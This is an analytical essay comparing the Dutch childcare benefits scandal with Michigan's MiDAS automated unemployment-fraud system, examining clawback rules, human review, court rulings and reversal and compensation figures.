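Neither the risk model nor the group checks would have done so much damage if a small error had led to a small correction. In an invented example, a family has childcare costs of €12,000 in a year and receives a benefit of €10,000. It must pay the other €2,000 itself, but it can prove only €1,500 of that. So it has proved €11,500 of the costs, and the state's share is five sixths:

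- Proportionate benefit: 5/6 × €11,500 = €9,583
- Proportionate clawback: €10,000 − €9,583 = €417
- Clawback under the all-or-nothing rule: €10,000

The rule makes the clawback 24 times as large, even though the child attended and the childminder received nearly all the money.

Parliament had not asked for benefits to be set at zero when parents had not paid their contribution. In 2009 the Benefits division asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could do this. He replied that it could set a lower benefit, that it should assess each case on its merits, and that he saw room for proportionate awards. He called the zero option "arguable". The division chose that option because it believed these parents were committing fraud. After the courts accepted this, the division also applied the rule to parents who had made administrative errors, such as forgetting a signature.

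Even the original targets had not all committed fraud knowingly. De Appelbloesem was a childminding agency whose clients had not paid their contributions. In October 2012 officials warned Weekers that full repayment would cost each of these parents about a normal year's salary, and asked whether all of them had known the arrangement was illegal. Weekers at first wanted to collect only the missing contributions, which in the example above would be €500. But in December the Council of State upheld a demand for full repayment in a similar case, and his officials told him that he no longer had a legal alternative. The division began reclaiming the money in June 2013. The parents could not recover it from De Appelbloesem, which had gone bankrupt.

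Under the December ruling, a childminder could also lawfully return a parent's contribution as a gift, provided the two had a proper agreement about it. Two families could therefore both pay nothing for childcare, yet one would keep its whole benefit while the other lost all of it.

Some senior officials were uneasy about the rule. Blokpoel testified that it was "incredibly far removed" from the way the same organisation handled taxes, where staff first asked whether a mistake was deliberate and usually just corrected it. In late 2014 tax officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution. Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, supported the idea, but officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs opposed a change and he did not pursue it. The rule remained in force until 2019.

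Officials could apply the rule without a computer, to any parent in whose file they found a fault, whatever had prompted the check. Childcare benefit has more conditions than the other benefits the division pays, and the amount depends on more variables, so faults were easier to find. Asscher, whose ministry was responsible for the policy, did not know how many parents the rule affected.

### The intent or gross negligence label

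A family with a €10,000 debt could ask for a personal payment plan, the arrangement for ordinary debtors, which set affordable payments over two years. For another three years, the tax authority could deduct any unpaid remainder from the family's benefits and tax rebates. Officials refused the plan if they thought the debt probably resulted from intent or gross negligence.

The family then had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. On a debt of €10,000 that is €417 a month, so the family in the example would pay the amount of the proportionate clawback every month for two years. If the family fell behind, the authority could seize its car or force the sale of its home, and there was generally no limit on how long the authority could pursue the debt. The label could also exclude the family from debt counselling.

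Parents could thus be given the label because they asked for help. According to internal memos that the Dutch House of Representatives' committee obtained, the authority had rejected about two thirds of requests for personal plans on these grounds. In many cases no second official reviewed the decision. A common reason was that the parent was late to report that the childcare had stopped. That may be careless, but it is weak evidence that the parent meant to deceive. Alexandra van Huffelen, a later junior finance minister, estimated that the authority had labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people between 2012 and 2019. Most of the cases concerned childcare benefit, and according to the memos, the people labelled often had the largest debts and the lowest incomes.

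It is less certain that the size of a debt was enough for a parent to get the label. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority gave the label by default, without any verification, to parents whom it had already marked as fraudsters and who had either received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000.

Amnesty International cites the parliamentary inquiry for the €3,000 threshold, but the committee had found only a proposal for it. An official memo from February 2016 suggested automatically giving the label to parents who owed more than €3,000, so that staff could quickly clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. The committee did not know what happened to the proposal. Other documents confirm that the authority used some financial threshold, but it could have been a minimum below which officials did not consider the label and above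 which they still judged cases individually.

In either case, the all-or-nothing rule made the label more likely, because it turned a proportionate debt of €417, far below the €3,000 threshold, into one of €10,000. If the authority did adopt the proposal, it inferred dishonesty from the size of a debt that its own rule had inflated. That would be the closest the Dutch affair came to MiDAS, where Michigan inferred dishonesty from an unanswered form.

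The tax authority also kept a blacklist, a database called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, roughly "fraud signalling facility"), in which staff recorded people they associated with possible fraud. An entry was a suspicion and not a formal decision, but other staff could see it when they looked the person up. FSV was used across the tax authority and included many people who had never claimed childcare benefit. The authority took it offline in February 2020. Blacklists fell outside the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, so the committee did not establish how many of the parents in the affair were on the list or how it affected them.

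### How much of this was the algorithm's fault?

Amnesty International's account focuses on discrimination. It argues that using citizenship as a risk factor amounted to racial profiling, and that parents could not defend themselves against a model that nobody would explain to them. It adds that officials who reviewed the selected applications could label a parent a fraudster over any error, however minor. But it also says that not all the harm came from the discriminatory practices it describes, and calls the model a "small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal.

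A case summary from the University of Antwerp gives software a much larger role. It says that one algorithm looked for mistakes in parents' documents, and that the slightest mistake led to an automatic stop and a full clawback. This is hard to reconcile with the parliamentary inquiry's account, in which officials did the checking that led to the clawbacks. The summary also says that a second algorithm scored parents for risk, and that those it selected lost their benefit without any official assessing them. This contradicts the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which found that selected applications went to an official for manual review. Finally, the summary says that the division decided to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian parents, but the regulator established only that staff had retrieved their records.

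The order of events is the best argument against treating the algorithm as the main cause. The division chose the all-or-nothing rule in 2009, four years before it had the model. The tips about Dadim came from health inspectors in 2011, and the tax authority told the regulator that CAF did not use the model to select its cases. The parents at De Appelbloesem and Dadim would have received their bills even if the model had never existed. But a parent whom the model selected over a small shortfall would have faced a correction like the €417 in the example, had it not been for the all-or-nothing rule.

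Both parliamentary inquiries emphasised the role of institutions. The Dutch House of Representatives' 2020 committee blamed inflexible legislation, politicians who demanded action against fraud, a tax authority that ran the benefit as a mass process, and the courts. The committee had no mandate to examine risk profiles that used nationality, which weakens its findings as evidence about the model.

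A second committee did examine them in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), or "Blind to people and justice". Its main conclusion, presented in the House's *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, was that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens in a hardened political climate. The title of journalist Jesse Frederik's 2020 article on the affair in *De Correspondent*, which translates as "Tens of thousands of victims, but no perpetrators", also suggests a failure with no single culprit.

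None of this answers the complaint about discrimination, since checking a parent partly because of her nationality wrongs her even if her papers turn out to be in order. The disparity also went beyond the model. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' preliminary study, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2022), examined whether the division's methods as a whole fell more heavily on people of foreign origin. It covered 2014 to 2018 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). According to the trade publication Nextens, it found that parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely to be suspected of fraud.

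The citizenship indicator can explain only part of such a gap, because many people of foreign origin are Dutch citizens and the model counted them as Dutch. Other indicators may have acted as proxies for origin, and officials' choices about which agencies to pursue may also have contributed. It remains unclear whether anyone singled out foreigners on purpose. The 2024 committee told the House (Tweede Kamer) that it had not investigated the intentions of those involved.

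The model and the officials may also have reinforced each other's errors. When CAF staff looked up the risk scores of an agency's clients, a group with many foreign parents would tend to look riskier, partly because of the citizenship indicator. The University of Antwerp argues that the division's targeting of foreigners also led the model to rate them as risky. This is plausible because the model was trained on applications that the division considered incorrect, and officials would have found the most errors where they looked hardest. In February 2014 the anti-fraud managers also decided to add CAF's files to the sources for risk selection. But the division did not document how it trained the model before March 2016, so the records do not show whether those files affected the scores.

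## Had a person looked before the sanction fell?

In Michigan, usually no one had looked at the case before the sanction fell, although staff handled more of the cases than the common account suggests, and claimants often didn't lose money until months later. In the Netherlands, an official did look at the applications that the risk model selected. In the group cases, officials decided to stop the benefit first and checked the families' papers afterwards.

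The common account of MiDAS is that no human took part and that the punishment was immediate. Carr, for example, writes of an "immediate suspension of benefits". This account comes partly from the complaint in the Cahoo lawsuit. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) repeated the complaint's claims that "no human being took part in this process" and that a claimant's right to benefits ended at once, but the judges had not tested these claims. The officials had asked the court to dismiss the case before the parties had gathered evidence, and at that stage a court has to assume that the complaint is true. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary on the legal website Justia, presents both claims as facts.

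The evidence that the parties later collected is less tidy. The order of events depended on the kind of case:

| Kind of case | Suspicion | Finding | Loss of money | First examination of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, software decides | Mismatch in records or employer's objection | MiDAS, after silence or certain answers | Current benefits at or soon after the finding; refunds and wages often months or years later | After a protest or in a later review, if at all |
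| Michigan, staff decide | Same | Examiner using the same logic tree | Same | Often no earlier |
| Netherlands, model selects | High risk score | Official, after a check | New amount on hold during the check; any clawback later | Before the decision |
| Netherlands, group case | Tip about a childminding agency | Managers stop the benefit of all its clients | From the stop date; clawbacks later | After the decision to stop |

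### Who decided the Michigan cases

MiDAS kept a log of each case as it moved from one stage to the next. If an employee moved it, their user name appeared beside the stage. If the software did, the word "batch" appeared. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the December 2020 ruling on whether the contractors could be sued, Judge Lawson went through the files of the five plaintiffs:

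| Plaintiff | Who opened the case | Who decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Patti Jo Cahoo | Employee | Disputed |
| Kristen Mendyk | Employee | "Batch" |
| Khadija Cole | Employees | "Batch" |
| Michelle Davison | Employee | Employees |
| Hyon Pak | Employee | "Batch" |

An employee opened all five plaintiffs' cases, so it is wrong to say that no human took part in them. But an employee could open a case without deciding whether the claimant had lied, and in at least three of the five, the software handled the case from then on. A group of five people who chose to sue is also not enough to establish how often staff were involved across tens of thousands of cases.

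Cahoo's is the one file in which it is unclear whether a person looked before the sanction. Kevin Smith, who testified for the UIA, thought an examiner had taken the actions that led to the fraud finding, but he also said he had not seen the screen listing the stages of her fraud case, where the word "batch" would have appeared.

### Kristen Mendyk's file

Mendyk received benefits from July 2011 to March 2012, and a former employer objected. The UIA sent her one questionnaire in July 2012, before MiDAS existed, and another on 4 November 2013. She answered neither questionnaire. Both went to an address in Saint Charles, Michigan, where she says she no longer lived. An employee with the user name "wisemans 1" opened three fraud cases against her, and all three were decided under the name "batch".

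The agency mailed the fraud determinations on 4 November 2013, 12 November 2013 and 15 January 2014. The first two went out before the 14-day deadline for answering the second questionnaire. They may have been based on her silence in 2012, but Lawson does not explain the dates. By late February the agency was demanding $32,748, more than two thirds of it in penalties.

Katherine Potter, another witness for the UIA, reviewed the file and said that an examiner had made the determinations. Lawson found it curious that she did not address the log. In the log, "Batch" appeared beside each change from "pending adjudication" to an issued decision, and beside the change to "issue closed". These changes came within several seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

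An examiner could in theory have reached a decision during the day and left the software to issue it at night. But Lawson wrote that the way to establish human involvement was to find an employee's edit in the file, and the only employee he names in his account of these decisions is the one who opened the cases. The log is better evidence than Potter's opinion because MiDAS created it at the time, while she was reconstructing events years later.

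The agency reconsidered Mendyk's case after the U.S. Department of Labor had reviewed Michigan's automated decisions. An employee mailed her a new determination on 12 October 2016, but the post office returned it as undeliverable. By then the agency had taken $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Lawson's ruling says in one place that these seizures ended in July 2014 and in another that they ended in July 2016, both before the agency reconsidered her case.

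Mendyk may have meant to deceive the agency. She conceded that she had reported the wrong wages and said it was a mistake. During her bankruptcy in 2017, she signed an agreement in which she admitted fraud and promised to pay $6,793.70. But there is no sign in the file that anyone considered her intent before MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud.

Pak's case shows how little a human step could add. He had answered questionnaires by hand in September 2012. MiDAS could not process handwriting, so in December 2014 an employee entered his replies and opened the fraud cases. Somebody at the agency must therefore have had his explanations in front of them. About four hours later, "batch" moved the cases from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed". The agency issued four fraud determinations the same day, which it later reversed.

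### Staff who followed the logic tree

Employees handled nearly all of Michelle Davison's case. Her former employer said she had quit, while she said she had been laid off. An employee opened an investigation on 7 October 2014, and the questionnaire went out the next day to an address in Flint. On 22 October, 14 days after the questionnaire went out, the agency mailed a notice that she was ineligible. The notice came back as undeliverable in November.

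On 29 December Davison phoned the UIA about her online account and gave it a new address. The agency now had a returned letter, which suggested an innocent reason for her silence, and an address where it could reach her. It did not resend the questionnaire, but on 15 January 2015 it sent another fraud determination to the new address. Davison won a late appeal in May 2017, although she could not remember exactly when she had moved and had accepted responsibility for keeping her address up to date.

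"Batch" appears only once in the relevant part of Davison's file, beside a step before the decision. Her case passes if the test is whether a human made the finding. But the employees applied the same rule about unanswered forms as MiDAS, so they reached the outcome it would have produced.

The contractors, FAST and CSG, relied on cases like hers when they called auto-adjudication a "myth". They argued that human examiners had decided the cases of four of the five plaintiffs, and that Cole could not prove that software had decided hers. They said "batch" merely automated "the purely ministerial 'determination' step", meaning a step that calls for no judgement. That description may be fair, but this step was the finding that a person had intentionally deceived the state. If it called for no judgement, people working on the earlier stages could not have supplied the judgement missing from that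 finding.

Lawson answered that the plaintiffs' claim did not depend on whether an employee or MiDAS applied the logic tree. Either way, the tree required a fraud finding when a claimant did not reply. Even if employees had been involved at every step, the plaintiffs could still complain that the agency had harmed them without adequate notice or a fair chance to respond.

According to Judge Batchelder of the federal appeals court, only answer 8 on the questionnaire, "Other", took a case out of automatic decision-making. Answers 2 to 5, such as having reported net instead of gross pay, led MiDAS to treat the overpayment as a mistake. If a claimant chose any answer except 8, she wrote, MiDAS ignored whatever they added in the blank space below.

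### When did the sanction fall?

The federal appeals court split over the second half of the common account, that the punishment was immediate. In 2019 it had to decide whether qualified immunity let six UIA officials avoid the lawsuit. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established.

The Sixth Circuit refused the officials immunity on the main claim, that the agency had denied the plaintiffs due process. According to the complaint, which the court took as true, MiDAS ended benefits and the agency seized tax refunds without first giving people proper notice and a hearing. Officials had known since *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 U.S. Supreme Court decision, that they must offer a hearing before they cut off welfare payments, and the court saw no reason why using a computer should change that. It threw out two other claims,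 about unequal treatment and unlawful seizure.

A new panel of three judges from the same court heard the case again in 2023, when it was much smaller. Lawson had refused to let it proceed as a class action and had dismissed Pak's claim because Pak had suffered no constitutional injury. Four plaintiffs remained, and the appeal concerned only the responsibility of two officials, former director Sharon Moffet-Massey and her adviser Stephen Geskey, for the wording of the questionnaires and notices.

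Chief Judge Sutton, writing for the majority in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), pointed out that all four plaintiffs had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them, so MiDAS had not cut off any payments to them. They lost money months or years after the notices, when the state refused them new benefits, intercepted their refunds or garnished their wages. Before then, they had 30 days to protest and several levels of appeal. *Goldberg* was about stopping payments that people were still receiving, and the majority found no earlier case that clearly condemned what had happened here. The majority granted both officials immunity without deciding whether the forms were constitutional.

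Sutton wrote for the majority that it made no sense to let a computer program make fraud findings that depended on a person's intent. But the court would have ruled the same way if employees had carried out the whole process, because its decision turned on whether people had an opportunity to object before losing money.

Judge Batchelder dissented. In her view the sanction fell when the agency issued the determination, because that was when it declared the claimant guilty, disqualified them and imposed the penalty. The notices invited claimants to "protest" a decision that the agency might later reverse, which implied that the charge was no longer waiting to be proved. The only process before the determination was the questionnaire, which never mentioned fraud. Appeals came too late to count, since nothing had forced the agency to act quickly. She would have let a jury decide whether the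 two officials were liable.

The majority was right about when these four people lost money. Its ruling gives little information about claimants who were still drawing benefits when MiDAS accused them. A fraud finding ended current benefits, so the common account may be accurate for those claimants. The majority said it would apply the 2019 ruling again if the state had cut off benefits without any process.

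A delay also protects people only if someone uses it to examine the case. Sutton described the fraud findings as interim, marking people for further review. But if a claimant did not protest, the next step was a demand for payment. Cole says she learned of her debt from a statement in the summer of 2016, more than a year after the findings. Davison says she found out when the tax authorities intercepted her refund.

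A protest did not guarantee a review before the agency took the money. Grant Bauserman protested, but the agency intercepted his tax refund before reviewing his case. In Mendyk's case, too, the agency's second review came after both of the dates that the judges might choose as the date of the sanction.

The 2023 ruling left the claims against FAST and CSG for a jury to hear, but the plaintiffs dropped the suit in January 2024, as Muyskens (2024) reported in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*. The four received $180,000 in return, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The settlement left open how much blame the contractors deserved. Lawyers for both companies said they would have won at trial, and FAST said the plaintiffs had conceded that it was not responsible for any of the harm.

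### What the Dutch officials knew

Dutch officials reviewed the model-selected cases earlier than most Michigan staff did, checking draft decisions before they became final. Amnesty International says that the selected parents had their benefits suspended. The Dutch data protection authority described a narrower measure, a hold on the new amount while an official checked it. For a family applying for the first time, either measure would have meant much the same thing, because the family would have received no benefit during the check.

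According to Amnesty, the official had to review the application by hand but received no information about why the model had given it a high risk score. The official therefore did not know whether the reason was the distance to the childminder, the parent's citizenship or something else.

Officials were not told why the model had given a parent a high score, which made it harder to correct. An official who knew that citizenship had raised the score could have discounted it, particularly if the parent's right to live in the Netherlands was not in doubt. If the official knew that the distance looked odd, they could have asked only about that. Without a reason, officials would naturally check everything, and childcare benefit had so many conditions that a thorough check was likely to find some fault.

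One argument for keeping the reasons from reviewers is that some might have treated a parent more harshly if they had seen that the parent was foreign. But reviewers who do not see the reasons need to understand that a high score is not evidence of wrongdoing, and Amnesty says the authority trusted the algorithm without proper oversight. It also says the authority had an incentive to recover as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were true. The share of selected applications that officials approved unchanged is missing. If it was high, the reviewers were judging independently, and if it was close to zero, they probably were not.

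In the group cases, officials did know the reason for the suspicion. It was a tip about the childminding agency that contained almost no information about any particular family. In the Eindhoven case, managers decided to stop the parents' benefit before officials had examined the individual families or the agency's books.

The "soft stop" allowed an official to look at a family's documents before the payments ended, provided that the family understood the letter and sent all the proof by the deadline. In Michigan, failing to reply led to a fraud finding, while in these Dutch cases the family lost its benefit, a result the division reached without a logic tree.

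### Being present and judging the evidence

In September 2015, the U.S. Department of Labor set out two separate requirements in an email to Moffet-Massey, which Lawson quoted in his March 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Every fraud determination required a complete investigation in which the claimant could rebut the allegations beforehand, and "the determination may not be made by an automated system." Davison's case meets the second requirement, since employees made the decision. It is hard to see how it meets the first, since the agency never put the allegation to her at an address where it knew she could be reached.

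Michigan later acknowledged that it had failed to have a human double-check the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024). A meaningful check would have required an employee to compare the employer's figures with the claimant's account and ask whether a false statement was deliberate, with the freedom to conclude that it was not. Confirming only that the form had not come back would have repeated what MiDAS had already done.

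In the Dutch model cases, even if an official examined the evidence before the decision and got every fact right, the all-or-nothing rule would still turn a small shortfall into a demand for the whole year's benefit.

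## How many of the findings were wrong?

The UIA eventually reversed about 70 percent of the fraud determinations that claimants had not appealed, including 85 percent of those that MiDAS had decided on its own. The Netherlands has no comparable figure. By the end of 2025 the Dutch government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims of the affair, but it did so to compensate them, under rules that often left open whether the original benefit decision had been correct.

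Michigan's percentages vary because different people judged different sets of cases:

| Cases | Who judged them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 22,427 fraud cases, reviewed in 2016 | UIA | 93% reversed |
| 40,195 unappealed fraud cases resolved by computer, final results in 2017 | UIA | 85% reversed |
| 22,589 unappealed fraud cases referred to an investigator, final results in 2017 | UIA | 44% reversed |
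| Fraud appeals covered by a 2016 audit | Administrative law judges | 8% affirmed, 64% dismissed, 22% sent back |
| Appeals of all kinds, year to September 2016 | Administrative law judges | 41% reversed or modified |

### Where the 93 percent came from

The best-known figure comes from the UIA, which said in December 2016 that it had finished reviewing 22,427 fraud cases and had overturned 93 percent of them, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency overturned 20,965 determinations and upheld 1,462. The agency carried out the review at the request of Sander Levin, a Democratic congressman from Michigan. The U.S. Department of Labor also took part, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

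The review covered less than half of the 53,633 fraud cases that MiDAS flagged between late 2013 and mid-2015 (total from Michigan Public's *State review*). The cases were not a random sample, because the agency started with those that the computer had decided without staff. There was therefore no reason to expect the same result in the others.

The agency's figure of 20,965 reversals counted cases, and one person could have several. News reports often turned it into "at least 20,000 people" wrongly accused. The agency later estimated that about 50,000 cases involved about 40,000 people. At that ratio, the reversals would have cleared roughly 17,000 people.

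### The 2017 review

In January 2017 the agency began reviewing the remaining cases. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes them as cases that the computer identified but that later involved staff and contact with the claimant. By May the agency had reviewed 14,454 of about 28,000 such cases, reversing 6,872 (47.5 percent) and confirming the other 7,582.

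The final results, released in August, covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it had reversed the determinations in 85 percent of the 40,195 cases that the computer had originally resolved, and in 44 percent of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. Altogether the agency reversed 43,928 determinations, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

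The 93 percent and the 85 percent both describe cases that the computer decided, but the August group had almost 17,800 more cases than the group in the first review. At most about 5,400 of these could have come from the group with staff involvement, which shrank from about 28,000 cases to 22,589. More than 12,000 must therefore have been new to the review, and the agency did not explain where they came from. If the August group included every case from the first review and those results stood, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the added cases.

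The boundary between the two groups also depended on the wording. In May the agency described cases with "some level of staff involvement". In August it distinguished cases the computer had resolved from those referred to an investigator. Hyon Pak's fraud cases fit both the May description and the computer-resolved group in August, because an employee had opened them and typed in his answers before the software closed them. Any comparison between the 85 and the 44 percent, including as evidence about human review, has to allow for this uncertainty.

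The 62,784 cases exclude another 4,955 that had been settled on appeal. Even if claimants had won 92 percent of those, including them would raise the share of wrong determinations only from 70 to about 72 percent.

### What the judges decided

The figures on appeals come from the Michigan Auditor General's 2016 audit, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)*. According to the Associated Press, judges affirmed the computer's fraud finding in 8 percent of the appeals, dismissed 64 percent and asked the agency to look again in 22 percent.

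"Dismissed" is ambiguous, because a judge can dismiss either the accusation or the claimant's appeal. Here it seems to have meant mainly the accusation. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* describes the same 64 percent as "reversed or dismissed". In FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), a claimants' representative complained that people took time off work and travelled to hearings, only for the case to be dismissed when they arrived. The same thing happened to Theresa Martin, the part-time worker whose weekly figures had differed from her employer's.

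Some publications overstated the audit's findings. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) turned the 8 percent into a "92% error rate", which counts every case sent back to the agency as an error, although the judge had not yet decided it. WDET reported that the Auditor General had found almost all of some 30,000 flagged people innocent, but the audit's percentages covered only people who had appealed, and they may have had stronger cases than those who did not. The 92 percent, which is based on judges' decisions on appeals, is also easily confused with the 93 percent from the agency's review of its own files.

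According to the same audit, judges sided with the UIA in only 21 percent of appeals that did not involve fraud. Its 8 percent success rate in fraud appeals therefore partly reflects how the agency fared before judges in general, though that rate is still much lower than 21 percent.

The agency's own figure for appeals of all kinds looks better, with judges reversing or modifying 41 percent of its decisions in the year to September 2016. That is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 21 percent, unless the agency did much better in the later period or left dismissals out of its count. The agency pointed out that hearings often bring out facts it did not have. A reversal can therefore mean that the agency decided reasonably on the information it had. But in the fraud cases, much of that information was missing because Form 1713 had not told claimants what they needed to explain.

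### What a reversal meant

A reversal withdrew the accusation of fraud, but it did not by itself show that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency published a breakdown of its reasons in May 2017, in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It covers the 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement:

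| Reason for reversal | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over the quarter | 72% | 4,950 |
| The agency reached the claimant and got new information | 15% | 1,030 |
| Information on file had arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 345 |
| The state's hearing office had returned the case | 0.5% | 35 |

Income spreading was by far the most common reason, even in cases handled by staff. The U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed it as evidence that someone had worked in a week for which they reported no wages. The reviewers therefore reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which the agency said employers often would not do.

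The worker in the earlier example earned $7,200 in nine weeks and claimed benefits for the remaining four. If the employer ignores the agency's request for weekly figures, the reviewer reverses the finding. If a colleague earned the same $7,200 over all 13 weeks and lied about the last four, and the employer again doesn't answer, the reviewer has to reverse that finding too. In both cases the agency had no usable evidence and should not have accused the worker on the basis of an average, even though only the first worker was honest.

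The other 95 percent had not necessarily been overpaid, because if the agency never obtained the weekly wages, it usually could not know whether there had been an overpayment. This casts some doubt on its August statement that most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to. The statement may be true of the whole review, since the May figures cover only part of it. But to support it for the cases that rested on averaged wages, the agency would have needed evidence that it said was often unavailable.

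The agency could also uphold a finding against an honest person. In 15 percent of the May reversals, staff cleared the claimant because they had reached that person and learned something new. Claimants who had moved or no longer answered letters were less likely to be cleared this way. The first review therefore did not prove fraud in all 1,462 of the determinations it upheld.

### How many Dutch parents were victims?

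The Dutch government has recognised far more victims than it expected. When it decided in 2020 to compensate parents, it expected several thousand, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). By April 2021, 31,325 parents had applied. The number of applicants reached 49,491 that December and 68,376 when registration closed at the end of 2023. Late applications had raised it to 69,577 by 31 December 2025, Sandra Palmen, the junior finance minister responsible for compensation, told parliament in a progress report (*Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). By then the government had recognised 43,753 of the applicants, or 63 percent, as victims.

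The Uitvoeringsorganisatie Herstel Toeslagen (UHT) assessed applications in two stages. It did a quick check, then a fuller assessment in which staff looked at what had happened in each benefit year and asked for the parent's own account. According to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), 14,805 parents failed the quick check but were recognised in the fuller assessment. That is about a third of all recognised victims. Only 92 more were recognised after objecting to the outcome of the fuller assessment, although thousands of objections were still open at the end of 2025. Another 5,286 applicants gave up after failing the quick check, so it is unknown how many of them would have qualified.

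A separate panel, the Commissie van Wijzen, independently advised UHT on its intended refusals. In 2025 the panel disagreed with UHT in just over 3 percent of cases. Its job was to catch victims UHT might miss, not applicants UHT might recognise without good reason.

### Why recognition is not an error rate

In March 2020 the government sent parliament two reviews of the group cases: the final advice of the committee that had examined the Eindhoven case, and a report on CAF cases by the Auditdienst Rijk, the government's audit service (Rijksoverheid's *Aanbiedingsbrief eindrapport Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen en de auditdienst rijk* (2020)). The committee's advice became the basis for the scheme that compensates parents for how the authority treated them. That treatment is a separate question from whether each parent had been entitled to the benefit.

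Parents can qualify for recognition on three grounds: the authority was biased against them, the rules were too harsh, or officials wrongly applied the intent or gross negligence label. Palmen (2026) told parliament in July 2026 that about 34,000 parents had qualified because of institutional bias in at least one year. A parent can qualify on several grounds, so more than the remaining 10,000 or so may have suffered from harsh rules or the label.

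The last two grounds show most clearly that someone could be a victim even if the finding against them was correct. In the earlier example, a family could not prove that it had paid €500 of its contribution, and the Benefits division reclaimed €10,000. The family was a victim of harsh rules, but the official was right about the missing €500, and the courts at the time accepted the demand. Someone who owed a debt could also be a victim because officials had labelled them culpable without good reason. The estimate of 25,000 to 35,000 people with that label includes anyone for whom it was justified, so it is not a count of errors either.

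UHT did not systematically record why it had concluded that the authority was biased or the rules too harsh. Palmen said nobody had foreseen the need for this at the start, when the priority was to help parents quickly. The total therefore cannot be broken down by cause, such as targeting by CAF, a missing signature or lost letters.

It also combines very different degrees of harm. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, some recognised parents had repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years, or had seen the clawback quickly corrected. Others had debts in the tens of thousands of euros. About 60 percent of the recognised parents received the minimum compensation of €30,000 after the fuller assessment.

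Finally, the 63 percent is a share of the people who applied for compensation, whereas an error rate would be a share of all decisions to stop or reclaim the benefit. Some wronged parents may never have applied, but people with a grievance were more likely to apply than people who accepted their bill, so the rate among all parents with clawbacks could have been much lower.

### The dispute over the letters

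In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not really been victims, according to a summary by NL Times. *NRC* cited internal documents and seven people closely involved. The dispute is about parents who lost the benefit because they had not answered a request for information.

The Benefits division routinely sent these requests after the end of each year to parents whose childcare provider had sent no annual figures, or figures that differed significantly from the parent's own. It sent a reminder to parents who did not reply, and if they still didn't, it could reduce their benefit or set it to zero. Between 2007 and 2018 the division sent about 193,000 requests a year. On average 87 percent of parents responded, which leaves roughly 25,000 a year who did not.

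When such a parent applied for compensation, UHT looked for evidence that the division had asked for the information at least twice. If it found none, it could conclude that the parent had not had a fair chance to prove their entitlement, and recognise them as a victim of bias. It could do the same if a parent said they had replied but the reply could not be found. UHT gave parents the benefit of the doubt because it assumed that no complete record of the old letters existed.

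In 2024, however, UHT learned of a database that logged the letters. Auditdienst Rijk's *Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties* (2026) examined the log for 130 parents whom UHT had compensated for these reasons. It contained a request to all of them and a reminder to 129. UHT had compensated 124 of the parents because it could not show that the division had asked often enough. According to the log, ten of those had sent information, and some of the others had done so later. The other six parents said they had replied, but the auditors found no reply within the deadline.

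The ministry did not explicitly deny the figure when it responded to *NRC* in June, but in July Palmen rejected it and called the article's account incorrect or incomplete. She argued that the log shows only that a standard letter went out. A parent might have replied at a tax office counter, or after the division had closed the year in its database. An unanswered letter was also only one of the circumstances UHT considered, so a parent might still qualify for another reason. She said a reliable figure would require reassessing every parent, which she thought impractical and likely to cause great unrest. But she also considered it implausible that replies had been lost on a large scale.

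The audit is strong evidence that UHT was wrong to assume that letters had not gone out. It does not confirm *NRC*'s figure of 20,000, because the auditors picked only parents who had been compensated over missing letters or replies, and did not estimate how many such parents there were. They also did not judge whether anyone in the sample was a victim. The figure is still based on *NRC*'s own sources and documents.

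Even if *NRC* is right, subtracting 20,000 from the total would not give the number of wrong clawbacks, because a mother who ignored two letters may still have paid for every hour of childcare she claimed. The division would have had a procedural reason to stop her benefit, but she would have lost money for which she met all the other conditions.

### What nobody measured

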